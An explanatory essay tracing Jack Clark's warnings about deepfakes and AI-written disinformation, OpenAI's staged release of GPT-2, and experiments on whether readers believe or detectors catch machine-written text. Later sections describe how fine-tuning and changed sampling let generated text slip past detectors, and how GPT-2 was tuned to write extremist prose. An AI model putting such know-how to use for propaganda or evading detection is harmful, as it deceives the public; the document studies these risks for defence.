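# Jack Clark on synthetic media, deepfakes and AI-enabled disinformation

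## Clark's warnings of 2018 and 2019 and the reasoning behind them

Jack Clark writes Import AI, a newsletter that summarises new AI research, and co-founded the AI company Anthropic. He worked as a technology journalist for seven or eight years, finishing at Bloomberg and BusinessWeek, before he joined the research company OpenAI. He was its strategy and communications director in April 2018 and its policy director by June 2019. In 2018 and 2019 he warned that AI would make it cheap to fake text, images, sound and video, and that people would use the fakes for propaganda and fraud. He gave these warnings in the newsletter, in a co-written report and twice before the US Congress.

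Synthetic media is text, images, audio or video that software generates or alters, increasingly with AI. A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered video, image or recording that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. A cheapfake misleads through ordinary editing, without AI. The best-known cheapfake of the period was a doctored video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, which drew millions of views on Facebook within 48 hours. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads in order to deceive, whatever tools were used to make it. The law professors Danielle Citron and Bobby Chesney introduced the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that wrongdoers gain when they can dismiss real recordings as fakes.

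### Forecasts from an Oxford workshop

The first warning came in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report that lists Clark third among 26 authors in order of contribution. It considered what criminals, states and others might do with AI that already existed or was plausible within five years. Its political scenarios included realistic video of state leaders making inflammatory remarks they never made, messages tailored to individual voters in swing districts, and bots that flood a channel with noise to make real information hard to find. It also described how good forgeries would make it easier for people to deny true allegations, an effect known as the liar's dividend, though the report did not use that phrase.

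The reasoning about fraud was economic. Phishing messages trick people into handing over information or money, and spear phishing tailors the message to one victim. Generic messages cost almost nothing but rarely work, while tailored ones work better but require skilled labour to research the target and write something plausible. Software that did the research and writing would ease that trade-off. More people could run such attacks, and run them faster, against victims who had not previously been worth the effort. The attacker might not even need to speak the victim's language, and voice synthesis would open new ways to impersonate people. Clark and his co-authors had one good demonstration from researchers at the security firm ZeroFox, who had built a system that wrote tweets to suit each user's interests. Many recipients clicked the links. Clark and his co-authors knew of no publicly documented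 AI-based cyberattack outside such research experiments.

These forecasts came out of expert discussion at a workshop in Oxford, which Brundage and Avin chaired on 19 and 20 February 2017. Specialists gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, then broke into groups to think up scenarios and defences. A smaller group met the next day and voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and tractable. Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft and sent it to the participants and some outside experts. This was a sensible way to collect possibilities, but it gave little basis for ranking them. The scenarios carry no probabilities, and the co-authors warn that they are not "definitive forecasts" and admit to many disagreements among themselves. On video, they thought that recording and authentication were still ahead of forgery for the time being.

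Two months after the report came out, Clark took the subject to a House subcommittee. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) dealt mostly with ethical norms, the supply of AI researchers and the measurement of AI progress. In it, he also described how DeepFakes, then the name for one face-swapping technique, had put celebrities' faces into pornographic films, and asked what would happen when someone did the same to a politician. He called the potential for "automated synthetic propaganda" chilling and real. He thought that traditional controls did not fit the technology because it is software, runs on ordinary computers and has developers all over the world. He wanted researchers to think like attackers and to think twice before releasing anything that others could misuse with little effort.

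He also told the subcommittee that there was no indication DeepFakes had directly harmed anyone. That claim was doubtful with regard to non-consensual pornography, and it was soon out of date. That same month, April 2018, the Indian investigative journalist Rana Ayyub published a provocative article, and people responded by circulating deepfake sex videos of her. Citron later told Congress that Ayyub received rape threats, had her home address published, and had to withdraw from online platforms for months. Clark and his co-authors had focused mainly on elections and states rather than on this kind of harm to a private individual.

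### "Fake Everything"

In June 2018, Clark ran a special section on synthetic media in *Import AI #97*, titled "Fake Everything", which opened with a short timeline. In early 2017, the Montreal startup Lyrebird launched with synthetic voices of Donald Trump, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton. Late that year, pornographic DeepFakes appeared on Reddit, a free editing application followed, and websites began to clamp down. In 2018, a Belgian socialist party published a video of a synthetic Trump lecturing on climate change, and said it had meant to start a debate, not to trick anyone. Clark also reported that DARPA, the US military's research agency, would hold a contest that summer in making and detecting convincing synthetic images.

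The main item, headlined "Why all footage of all politicians is about to become suspect", covered *Deep Video Portraits* (2018), a new method from Kim, Garrido and colleagues that lets an actor control the head and face of someone else in a video. The software first fits a 3D face model to every frame of two videos, one of the actor and one of the target. Each frame becomes 261 numbers, which describe the shape and colouring of the face, its expression, the position of the head, the direction of the eyes and the lighting. The software then combines the target's identity and lighting with the actor's expression, head position and gaze, and draws a crude computer-graphics face from the result. A neural network turns this into a photorealistic frame and fills in the hair, shoulders and background, which the 3D model does not cover. The network is trained on real frames of the target paired with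 crude renderings of the same frames.

The method was worrying because it needed so little footage. *State of the Art on Neural Rendering* (2020), a later survey, gives five to ten minutes as typical. In one comparison, Kim and colleagues used 1.3 minutes, while an earlier system that matched Obama's lips to new audio used 17 hours. They also tested whether the results fooled people by showing five-second clips to two online groups of 135 and 69 viewers. Viewers rated the synthetic clips as real 47% of the time and the genuine ones 80% of the time. Synthetic footage of Vladimir Putin was the most convincing, at 65%. However, most of the clips were only 256 pixels square, and the method could not control the torso and produced visible faults at extreme head angles. The phrase "about to become suspect" went further than this evidence supported.

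Clark expected nation states, fringe groups and extremists to use such techniques to pollute public debate and erode trust in digital information, and thought society "woefully unprepared". He thought controlling their spread would be extremely difficult, doubted it was practical, and warned that it might harm useful science. He was most critical of the researchers, who had put Obama's expressions onto Putin and Ronald Reagan but, he complained, took no time to discuss the ramifications. That complaint is slightly overstated, because the paper includes one sentence near its end saying that wider access to good video editing "calls for additional care in ensuring verifiable video authenticity", for instance through invisible watermarks. The sentence does not mention politics, which was most of what concerned Clark.

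Two issues later, in *Import AI #99*, Clark reported on DeepPhish, a system from the security company Cyxtera Technologies. The company trained a model on web addresses that had worked in past phishing attacks so that it could generate similar ones. The rate at which fraudulent addresses got past automated detectors rose from 0.69% to 20.90%, though this doesn't measure how many people would have clicked on them. Clark was interested in the fact that largely the same components can learn to spot a fraudulent address or to produce one. He called AI an "omni-use" technology, meaning that its helpful and harmful uses rely on the same techniques.

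### The argument of June 2019

A year later, Clark (2019) based an argument on that word in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, which he prepared for the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's hearing on deepfakes on 13 June 2019.

Clark began by noting that computing power and software were getting cheaper and easier to use, as sound recording and photo editing had before them. The early equipment for both was expensive and awkward, but later versions were simple, and more bad actors used them as they spread.

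Clark then described faking, in technical terms, as mostly a matter of taking data from one distribution (roughly, a body of examples with a common character) and transposing it to another. For example, one person's speech comes out in another person's voice, a text takes on a given style or worldview, or a figure appears in a video or vanishes from it. People also use this operation to create things. A speech translator needs a synthetic voice, and related techniques help to analyse health data or to design bridges and custom-fitted medical devices. So researchers will keep improving the operation for good reasons, and anyone who wants to deceive will be able to use the improvements.

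The tools were also already public. While preparing the testimony, Clark and his colleagues looked online and found several Colab notebooks, programs that would let them train deepfake systems in a web browser, and a larger number of free code collections on GitHub. They also found paid services, but did not explore them in detail because there were so many free options. A desktop computer with a good graphics card was enough to run the tools.

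From this he concluded that it would be hard to design a technical control that stopped deepfakes without stifling much else, and that AI developers' habit of openness made it harder still. He thought it was often better to intervene outside the technology, for example by making it harder for criminals to spoof phone numbers in scams that use cloned voices. He also thought the public would have to learn to distrust digital media by default, unless it came with some sign of authenticity from a source they trusted.

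The weakest step in Clark's argument is from shared techniques to uncontrollable tools. A finished face-swapping application is not necessarily as hard to restrain as the mathematics it shares with other programs. Brundage and colleagues, including Clark, had judged that the crackdown by Reddit and other sites probably slowed the spread of deepfakes at least somewhat among less sophisticated users. OpenAI was also withholding the largest versions of its text-writing model, GPT-2, at the time. Clark's wording allows for some control, since he called it "difficult-by-default" rather than impossible.

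Distrust by default is the more troubling part of Clark's rule, as his own example shows. In a footnote he wrote that people who knew about deepfakes had already become more suspicious of government video in tense political periods, and cited the relationship between government footage and an attempted coup in Gabon. Suspicion can do this kind of damage even if nobody has made a fake, and a campaign to teach the public distrust could increase that suspicion. Citron told the same hearing, recorded in the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), that people needed to be "skeptical without being nihilistic", and that lessons about deepfakes should include the liar's dividend. The second half of Clark's rule, the sign of authenticity, therefore matters most, because without it the advice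 amounts to believing nothing.

### Direction without a date

Clark was more modest in his spoken statement to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence. He said he did not think AI was the cause of the problem, but an "accelerant" to something much older. The Pelosi video supports his view that the problem is older than AI, but casts doubt on how much AI accelerates it. Someone reached millions of people with crude manual editing, which suggests that the difficulty of forging convincing footage had not been holding deceivers back. If so, cheaper forgery adds less to the problem than the trend in cost would imply.

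In his answers that morning, Clark also pointed to other weak spots. He said corrections reach far fewer people than the first report, and he assumed that only a tiny minority of those who saw the Pelosi video would ever learn that it was doctored. Most people were passively enjoying media and did not much care. Fact-checking is slow and expensive, and fewer news organisations could afford it. AI did not create these conditions, but a larger supply of fakes would make them worse.

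Trends can show that a problem will grow, but not when, how widely or how severely. Fakes were going to get better and cheaper, and more people would be able to make them, which nobody at the hearing disputed. But when Representative Jim Himes asked David Doermann, a computer scientist who had run DARPA's media forensics programme, whether undetectable deepfakes were one, two, five or ten years off, Doermann described the risk without naming a year. Scale depends on how many people want to deceive and on what the platforms choose to spread. Severity depends on what audiences do with what they see, and viewers in the *Deep Video Portraits* study were asked only whether a clip looked real, not whether it had changed their minds. In his 2019 testimony, Clark mostly stayed within these limits, saying that the problem would get worse but not when or by how much. The 2018 headline went beyond them,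 and Clark returned to the accuracy of his forecasts in 2024.

### The remedies and the objections to them

Clark proposed technical, institutional and political remedies and expected none of them to work alone. On the technical side, he described a race between systems that generate fakes and systems that detect them, in which a better detector can help train a better generator. He wanted research into whether detectors could stay ahead in the long run. In the meantime, he said platforms should combine detection with other signals, such as signs that the uploading account is a bot, so that a forger who fools one classifier still has to get past the other checks.

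Doermann told the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence that, with the right hardware, he could say with high confidence in 15 or 20 minutes whether a single video was fake. "The problem," he said, "is doing it at scale." He called the existing detectors point solutions, each good against particular software. They worked only because forgers had so far concentrated on fooling the eye and had not covered their traces. Simple compression could destroy much of the evidence. Citron doubted that platforms would ever be able to filter deepfakes in advance. Clark's combination holds up better against these problems than detection alone would, because an account's behaviour does not depend on the pixels of a video. It would do little about people who pass on a fake in good faith, whom Doermann counted as part of the problem.

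The main institutional remedy was provenance, a record of where a piece of media came from and how people have edited it. A platform could verify that a clip came straight from a phone's sensors, editing software could export a log of changes, and anything of unclear origin would carry a visible label such as "information provenance unknown". Doermann disliked the word "authentication" for such schemes. Almost everything online has been modified, if only by a crop or a colour adjustment, and the kind of change matters. Adding a flower beside someone is different from replacing their face. An edit log would record both changes and leave the viewer to judge them, which is useful but less than Clark's name for the idea, "Verified Image", suggests.

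Satire raised a related difficulty. Citron thought that platforms should have taken the Pelosi video down, which Himes called one of the more frightening things he had heard that morning. He said it surely mattered whether the Russians or Mad magazine had posted it. Clark's plan avoids the worst of this problem because it relies on labels rather than removal, and when a member asked about a satirical deepfake of Mark Zuckerberg, Clark agreed that Facebook was right to leave it up. Still, a label reading only "fake" would not distinguish a joke from a smear. Somebody has to judge the context, and Clark admitted that the companies were "groping in the dark" over policy.

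Representative Denny Heck questioned whether labelling could be enforced. Citron had suggested that creators should label their own fakes, as with political advertisements, and Heck got her to concede that American law cannot reach a creator abroad. Clark wanted the platforms to apply the labels, which avoids that problem as long as people stay on those platforms. But he said that users quickly put together new platforms to evade the rules on the old ones, and he called the result "whack-a-mole". Heck also doubted that viewers would check claims themselves. A member of his family had posted a false story about congressional pensions that a look at the fact-checking site Snopes would have exposed. Doermann replied that this was a reason to attach the check to the item itself, so that nobody has to look for it.

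The political remedies drew the least opposition. Clark asked for public education about AI, more money for forensic research, and a government effort to measure how good the generators and detectors were. He wrote that the short answer to how good they were was "we don't know!" He suspected that large-scale regulation would come later, and thought that knowledge had to come first. Measurement also fits the rest of his case best. If trends show where the technology is heading but not when it will get there, someone has to keep checking how fast it is improving. Researchers publish most of this work openly, so the figures are not hard to compile. These benchmarks would track what the software can do, but governments would also need tools to find fakes already in circulation to learn what people were doing with it. Such tools came up repeatedly among the 25 people who answered Clark's survey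 before the hearing.

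## The fear of machine-written disinformation in the GPT-2 release

Four months before he testified about deepfakes, Clark helped decide how OpenAI would release GPT-2, a language model. A language model is an AI system that learns to predict the next piece of text and can therefore write. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, publishing a small version and holding back the full one, largely because it feared that people would use the system to deceive others. Clark co-wrote the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), with six others. The 2018 report on malicious use, which he also co-wrote, had asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold publication but left the question open, and OpenAI now had to answer it for GPT-2.

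### What GPT-2 did

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in a passage from all the words before it. The training text, about 40 gigabytes, came from 8 million web pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. To make it write, a user supplies an opening passage, called a prompt. The model assigns probabilities to possible next words, a program picks one of the more likely words and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

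GPT-2 continued a prompt with text likely to follow it, so the style of the prompt steered the output. Clark told Congress that in tests before the release, newsy prompts tended to yield something like a news article, while a fictional prompt could yield something like a children's story. Prompts in the style of online forums had a similar effect. Although GPT-2 wasn't designed to write propaganda, this range made him and his colleagues worry about fake news, impersonation of people who had written a lot online, and "troll-grade propaganda for social networks". MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) opened with a news report that the model made up from the start of a sentence about Russia declaring war because Donald Trump had accidentally fired a missile. The report included an invented quotation from the Russian side.

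OpenAI estimated that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, and did worse on technical ones. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Clark called the company's control over the output "fairly light", but OpenAI could increase that control by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on a narrower body of text. After fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, the model could write a review for a given star rating and product category, so it was already close to being a tool for fraud.

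### Why OpenAI held it back

In the announcement, OpenAI listed four malicious uses it could imagine for such models:

- generating misleading news articles
- impersonating others online
- automating abusive or faked content for social media
- automating spam and phishing

It also listed four helpful uses, including writing assistants and better speech recognition. It extended the 2018 report's economic argument to text, saying that GPT-2 and earlier work on images, audio and video implied that fake content and disinformation campaigns were getting cheaper. OpenAI said it was withholding the model because people might use large language models to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Disinformation was therefore the most prominent worry, though not the only one.

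In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with people in AI research, Shevlane reconstructed how OpenAI reached this decision. One anonymous interviewee, a senior member of OpenAI, remembered asking people whether "deep fakes for text" were something to worry about. Some urged the company not to release the model before the US midterm elections of November 2018. Around the turn of the year, the interviewee was generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit on a laptop in an airport, and colleagues became more alarmed when they saw how few attempts it took to get good samples. In January 2019, Google researchers listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting applications of a related system. OpenAI staff expected Google to publish such work in the usual way and wanted to frame the discussion first. The interviewee also said that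 withholding the model was partly "a symbolic thing".

Clark said in his testimony that it had been unclear how to gather evidence about the threat systematically, or how to weigh it against the benefits of giving scientists the model. OpenAI chose caution partly to start a conversation about publication norms, a research community's customs about what to publish, when and how fully. In its announcement, the company said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". Clark was more definite on the day of the release. He told MIT Technology Review that he expected the technology to mature in "one or two years" and thought people could then use it to spread propaganda, though he gave Congress no such date when he testified that June.

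OpenAI thus wanted both to limit misuse of GPT-2 and to practise for more dangerous models. It could achieve one aim without the other, but much of the argument that followed mistakenly treated them as one.

### Four releases in nine months

In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, it introduced the term "staged release" for publishing smaller models first and larger ones later. It first gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, but later used the slightly higher figures below.

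| Date in 2019 | Model released | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | It was withholding the larger models, the training data and the training code |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model of this quality |
| 20 August | 774 million | It had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

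OpenAI wanted to learn from each stage before starting the next. Clark told Congress that a gradual release let the company watch how the models spread and adjust its view of the threat. For the May decision, OpenAI considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others would publish their own versions, and how much demand there was for good uses. It also considered evidence of how people were using the models and experts' guesses about uses that nobody could observe.

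OpenAI gave some outsiders early access to the larger models. By August it had four research partners. Cornell University studied how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon looked for biases in the model, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could detect its output after fine-tuning. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, which Clark co-wrote, states that partners signed a non-commercial agreement to receive a model, used it through a secure interface, or did both.

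OpenAI gave several reasons for releasing the full model in November. Readers in the Cornell study had found its text only marginally more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version, and other organisations had released larger models since August. It also said that publishing the full model would help people building detectors, and that completing the plan would give other developers a test case to learn from. Less reassuringly, the Middlebury researchers had shown that they could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies.

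OpenAI's monitoring had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or documentation for such schemes and no actual instances of misuse. OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of all threats. That matters because a competent propagandist would not discuss plans where OpenAI could read them, and software could not yet identify machine-written text reliably enough to expose one. The public also had only the weaker models for most of the period. The monitoring was good evidence against the idea that amateurs were rushing to misuse GPT-2, but it revealed very little about what a government might be doing. Shevlane's interviewee said that in April a member of the policy team had warned that they were "nowhere near" having enough research to make good decisions.

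### Publicity and openness

Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was after attention. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that the company had emailed selected journalists under embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. The researcher Matt Gardner complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers that he knew of had. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. The Next Web faulted OpenAI for combining two stories, one about a particular system and one about the ethics of releasing such systems at all. The resulting headlines described an AI too dangerous to release, though OpenAI had never claimed to know that it was.

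Clark replied on Twitter that the point was to have the conversation and find better approaches. He asked who should assess the risk of a system whose capabilities only emerge in testing. He wrote in *Import AI* that the release had set off "a fairly significant and robust discussion". He added that spending several days in the middle of it had made him more sympathetic to articles about Twitter and mental health.

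Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, gave a fuller defence in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). He agreed that GPT-2 was mainly a bigger version of an existing model. But every layperson he had spoken to was amazed by it, and he thought that showing what was possible had alerted people to a danger he had been warning about for some time. Shevlane adds that a lab that calls its work dangerous is also calling it new and powerful, so any warning sounds like a claim for credit.

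The charge of publicity seeking seems about half right. OpenAI could hardly start a debate about norms in private, so it planned to attract attention. But the resulting coverage left out the uncertainty OpenAI had expressed in its announcement. Six months later, MIT Technology Review ran the headline *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

The complaint about openness had more substance. AI researchers normally publish their code and models so that others can check and extend them. Zhang (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, argued that this custom had driven the field's progress and let artists and the wider public see what AI could do. Zhang thought OpenAI's reputation was enough for people to trust one unverifiable result, but if other labs copied the policy, nobody could check their claims. Where a delay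 was warranted, Zhang wanted a commitment to a specific date. Eric Zelikman (2019), a Stanford student, replied in the same magazine with *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which proposed sharing the model with non-profit institutions under contract, for defined research.

OpenAI's partnerships resembled Zelikman's proposal, but they included only four groups, and some who wanted to study the model could not do so on the terms offered. Rowan Zellers of the University of Washington told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his group only a demonstration of a smaller version, with no way to change how it picked words. The group built its own system, Grover, which specialised in fake news. Zellers thought the biggest danger was that researchers would have no defence ready when adversaries built better generators. Shevlane doubted that access leads so easily to defence. A detector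 protects people only if websites are willing to run it on everything their users post and readers care about the result. Still, he found that limited access led directly to some of the replications, so the policy was partly self-defeating on this point.

### Doubts about the threat

Zhang also thought OpenAI had misjudged the kind of danger. He argued that a destructive technology, such as a nuclear weapon, harms people whatever they know about it, while a deceptive one loses most of its power once people know that it exists. He gave the example of Photoshop, which he thought had left society mostly unharmed because everyone knows that almost anyone can use it to fake a photograph. He also found the samples too incoherent for anyone to misuse directly. In OpenAI's showpiece, a story about English-speaking unicorns, the animals have a single distinctive horn in one sentence and four horns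 in the next. (He softened his criticism of the unselected samples after one of GPT-2's creators pointed out that he had linked to the wrong page.) "You don't need AI to create fake news," Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, told MIT Technology Review. "People can easily do it :)".

Zelikman answered that fake news had never needed to be coherent, since it only had to repeat roughly what its headline claimed. He was more worried about astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. When someone flooded the US Federal Communications Commission with fake comments against net neutrality, the comments were recognizable as fake because they followed almost exactly the same formats. Writing varied comments by hand is slow and expensive, but a model like GPT-2 could produce any number of short, varied comments on any side of any issue. He also rejected the comparison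 with Photoshop, because people mostly inform each other in words and use pictures as support. Readers can learn to doubt photographs, but it is hard to see how a forum would work if its members had to doubt that anyone else on it was human.

Socher and Zelikman differ over whether the labour of writing was holding deceivers back. It plainly wasn't an obstacle to a single false story, as with the crudely edited Pelosi video, but it may well have been an obstacle to producing ten thousand different comments. That makes Zelikman's case more plausible, though neither these writers nor OpenAI had measured what a disinformation campaign spends on writing.

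### Replication

Howard estimated that copying GPT-2 would cost about $100,000. Its predecessor had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. GPT-2 had ten times the parameters, so he assumed it would need eighty processors, which would cost about $50,000 to rent for a month, and he doubled that to allow for trial and error. The total would stop small organisations but not a foreign government that wanted to swing an election, which he considered the most serious threat. Yet he saw value in a few months' warning, much as security researchers give people time to prepare before publishing a software flaw, and he ended undecided. Zelikman, who supported OpenAI, also expected a copy to appear within months.

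OpenAI had acknowledged in February that others could reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to allow time for discussion. The result was mixed. Hugging Face, a company that builds language software, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs each held back their larger model, although AI21 Labs thought the fake-news risk was overemphasised. The chip maker NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code but not the model. Shevlane's OpenAI interviewee attributed NVIDIA's decision to withhold the model to fear of bad publicity.

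Others released models as large as the full GPT-2 before OpenAI did. On 20 August, OpenAI noted that nobody had yet publicly released a model of that size. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, announced that they had put one online. Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September. Gokaslan and Cohen had used about $500,000 worth of free computing time from Google, mostly on extra attempts, and Gokaslan thought a patient person could do the job for under $10,000. By June 2024 the cost had fallen to around $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious actor could have downloaded something similar to the full GPT-2.

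In the most revealing case, one developer withheld his model because of an argument about norms, after warnings about disinformation had failed to convince him. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish his model unless someone changed his mind. Within a day he was on a call with Clark and some of GPT-2's creators. Clark explained the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had published, and talked about Russia's disinformation campaign during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the danger more seriously after that but still meant to publish. He then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. The researcher thought GPT-2 would do little direct harm, but wanted AI developers to get used to being careful before they built something worse. Leahy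 agreed at once and kept his model private, which later proved much weaker than GPT-2.

### What lasted, and whether caution prevented harm

AI companies continued to withhold large models after staged release fell out of use. OpenAI let researchers and developers use GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an online interface. Shevlane thinks this brought in outside researchers more easily than the partnerships had, and made the company more responsible for what people did with the model. In early 2020, Google withheld a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, citing safety and bias, and Microsoft withheld a language model with 17 billion. The debate about norms continued at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include the large AI companies. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found that people in AI policy had largely welcomed OpenAI's experiment, but that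 2019 had ended without agreement on firm norms.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to GPT-2, because Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers behind the Google and Microsoft models. A company that sells access to a model also has a commercial reason to keep it private.

It is even harder to tell whether the caution prevented any harm, because nobody can rerun 2019 with an immediate full release. The lack of visible misuse could equally mean that the delay worked, that GPT-2 was too erratic to be useful, that propagandists already had enough cheap writers, or that some people misused it and nobody noticed. Comparing the periods before and after the full release in November gives only rough evidence. Full-sized copies had been online since August, and investigators had no dependable way to recognise a sudden wave of machine-written propaganda, which would have suggested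 that the delay had been preventing misuse. The delay's value depends on what people did with the time. OpenAI's partners and the Grover team used it to test whether readers believe machine-written text and whether software can detect it.

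## What experiments found about machine-written text

Clark's warnings assumed that machine-written text would deceive or persuade people. Since 2019, researchers have tested whether readers can tell it from human writing, whether they believe it, and whether it changes their opinions. Success on one test does not imply success on the others, since a reader can believe a fake story without changing their opinions, and a chatbot can persuade someone who knows it is a machine. Clark co-wrote two of the reports on these tests and commented on others in *Import AI*.

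### Whether readers believed GPT-2

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested GPT-2's news stories on readers as part of OpenAI's partnership with Cornell. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) reported three experiments. Brundage worked at OpenAI, but Kreps paid for the study from her own research funds.

In the first experiment, researchers gave GPT-2 the opening one or two sentences of a New York Times article about North Korea's anger over the seizure of one of its cargo ships, and had it write the rest. They tested the models with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They recruited about 500 people per model online, and each person read either a GPT-2 version or the original. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* reports that readers found the smallest model's stories credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger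 models the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to that for the real article.

The researchers generated 20 stories at a time and kept the three or four most readable. In their *Appendix* (2020), they explain that they threw out stories that had grammatical or factual errors or wandered off the subject, such as one that broke into a long paragraph about Easter cakes. They wanted to imitate a propagandist with decent English and some time to spare. That is a reasonable scenario, but it means the 75% figure applies to GPT-2's output after people had selected the best of it.

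In a later experiment, a script replaced the editor and cleaned up 300 stories from each model. For each model, 200 people rated how believable, accurate and clear a story was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the averages were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, from the smallest model to the largest. The gap between the two largest models was not statistically significant, and OpenAI took this into account when it released the largest one. Many readers said they could not follow the story's logic, and one noticed that the story implied the United States and North Korea had fought two nuclear wars. Some suspected fake news, but nobody said that the story lacked a human author. Readers often explained away mistakes they noticed because the story as a whole seemed plausible.

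The remaining experiment tested opinions as well as credibility. Kreps and colleagues took immigration stories from the Huffington Post, Fox News and the Associated Press, and showed people the original, a GPT-2 version, or a GPT-2 version with a disclaimer. Democrats and Republicans each found the story from their own side more credible, even without the outlet's name on it. The disclaimer lowered both groups' trust in the Huffington Post story, but did not affect Democrats' trust in the Fox story, which was already low. GPT-2 could produce a believable article, but none of the stories changed attitudes to immigration.

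### Telling machine from human

Kreps and her co-authors concluded that people largely cannot tell AI-written text from human-written text. That goes a little beyond their first experiment, which asked readers whether a story was credible, not who had written it. Other researchers asked about authorship directly. Ippolito and colleagues, whose work OpenAI summarised in its release report, found that online crowdworkers did about as well as chance, while university students who had first gone through examples did much better. Gehrmann and colleagues built a tool that highlights statistically unusual words, and it raised untrained readers' accuracy from 54% to 72%.

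Software did better under test conditions. OpenAI trained a detector that recognised text from the full GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. It tested such detectors on 5,000 human-written passages and 5,000 machine-written ones, whereas on most websites in 2019 machine-written text would have been far rarer. An accuracy figure does not say how the errors divide, so suppose the detector catches 95% of machine-written texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If a fraction *p* of all texts is machine-written, the fraction of flags that are correct is 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)). For 100,000 texts, this gives:

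| Machine-written texts | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 100 | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

When one text in a hundred is machine-written, people wrote about five of every six texts the detector flags. A platform that deleted every flagged text would mostly delete real people's posts.

The 95% accuracy also depended on favourable conditions. Accuracy passed 90% only at around 70 words, which is longer than a typical tweet. Detectors could fail badly on text generated with a different method of picking words from the one used in their training data. A propagandist could also fine-tune the model. When OpenAI fine-tuned it on Amazon reviews, a detector that relied on the original model was only 76% accurate.

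Researchers at the Middlebury Institute tested Grover, the University of Washington's system, as a detector of extremist text generated by fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. Grover missed most of the machine-written samples but correctly labelled nearly all the human writing. With so few false alarms, an investigator who sees even 1% or 2% of a network's posts flagged has reason to suspect that the network is using a language model. The sample was small, but the result suggests that detection is better suited to investigating groups of accounts than to judging single posts.

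### Extremist text and disinformation tasks

The Middlebury researchers had produced that text by fine-tuning GPT-2 on four collections of writing: anarchist, Marxist-Leninist, Islamist and far-right. They prompted each version with "The greatest danger facing the world today is", fed its last sentence back to it three times, and joined the results. They made about 50 samples per ideology. The models quickly picked up each movement's vocabulary, and a program that groups texts by topic separated the samples fairly cleanly.

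In one lapse, the far-right model spent several lines arguing that the left must destroy Christianity, then went back to attacking Islam. The researchers thought it had partly drawn on a passage in the terrorist Anders Breivik's manifesto that tries to rebut criticisms of Christianity. They planned a survey but had not yet shown the samples to extremists or ordinary readers. The test therefore showed that GPT-2 could imitate a movement's prose, but not that the text could recruit anyone.

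In 2021, CSET tested the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. GPT-3 did best at writing varied short messages on a single theme, such as climate change denial, and needed little human help. Zelikman had warned of something similar in 2019: floods of differently worded public comments. GPT-3 also wrote stories to fit a headline and rewrote news articles from a new political angle, though CSET tested this rewriting only on a small scale. It easily copied the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory, but CSET could not tell how potential followers would respond. A person working with GPT-3 could within minutes produce credible messages aimed at racial or religious groups, and the model supplied stereotypes and racist language for them.

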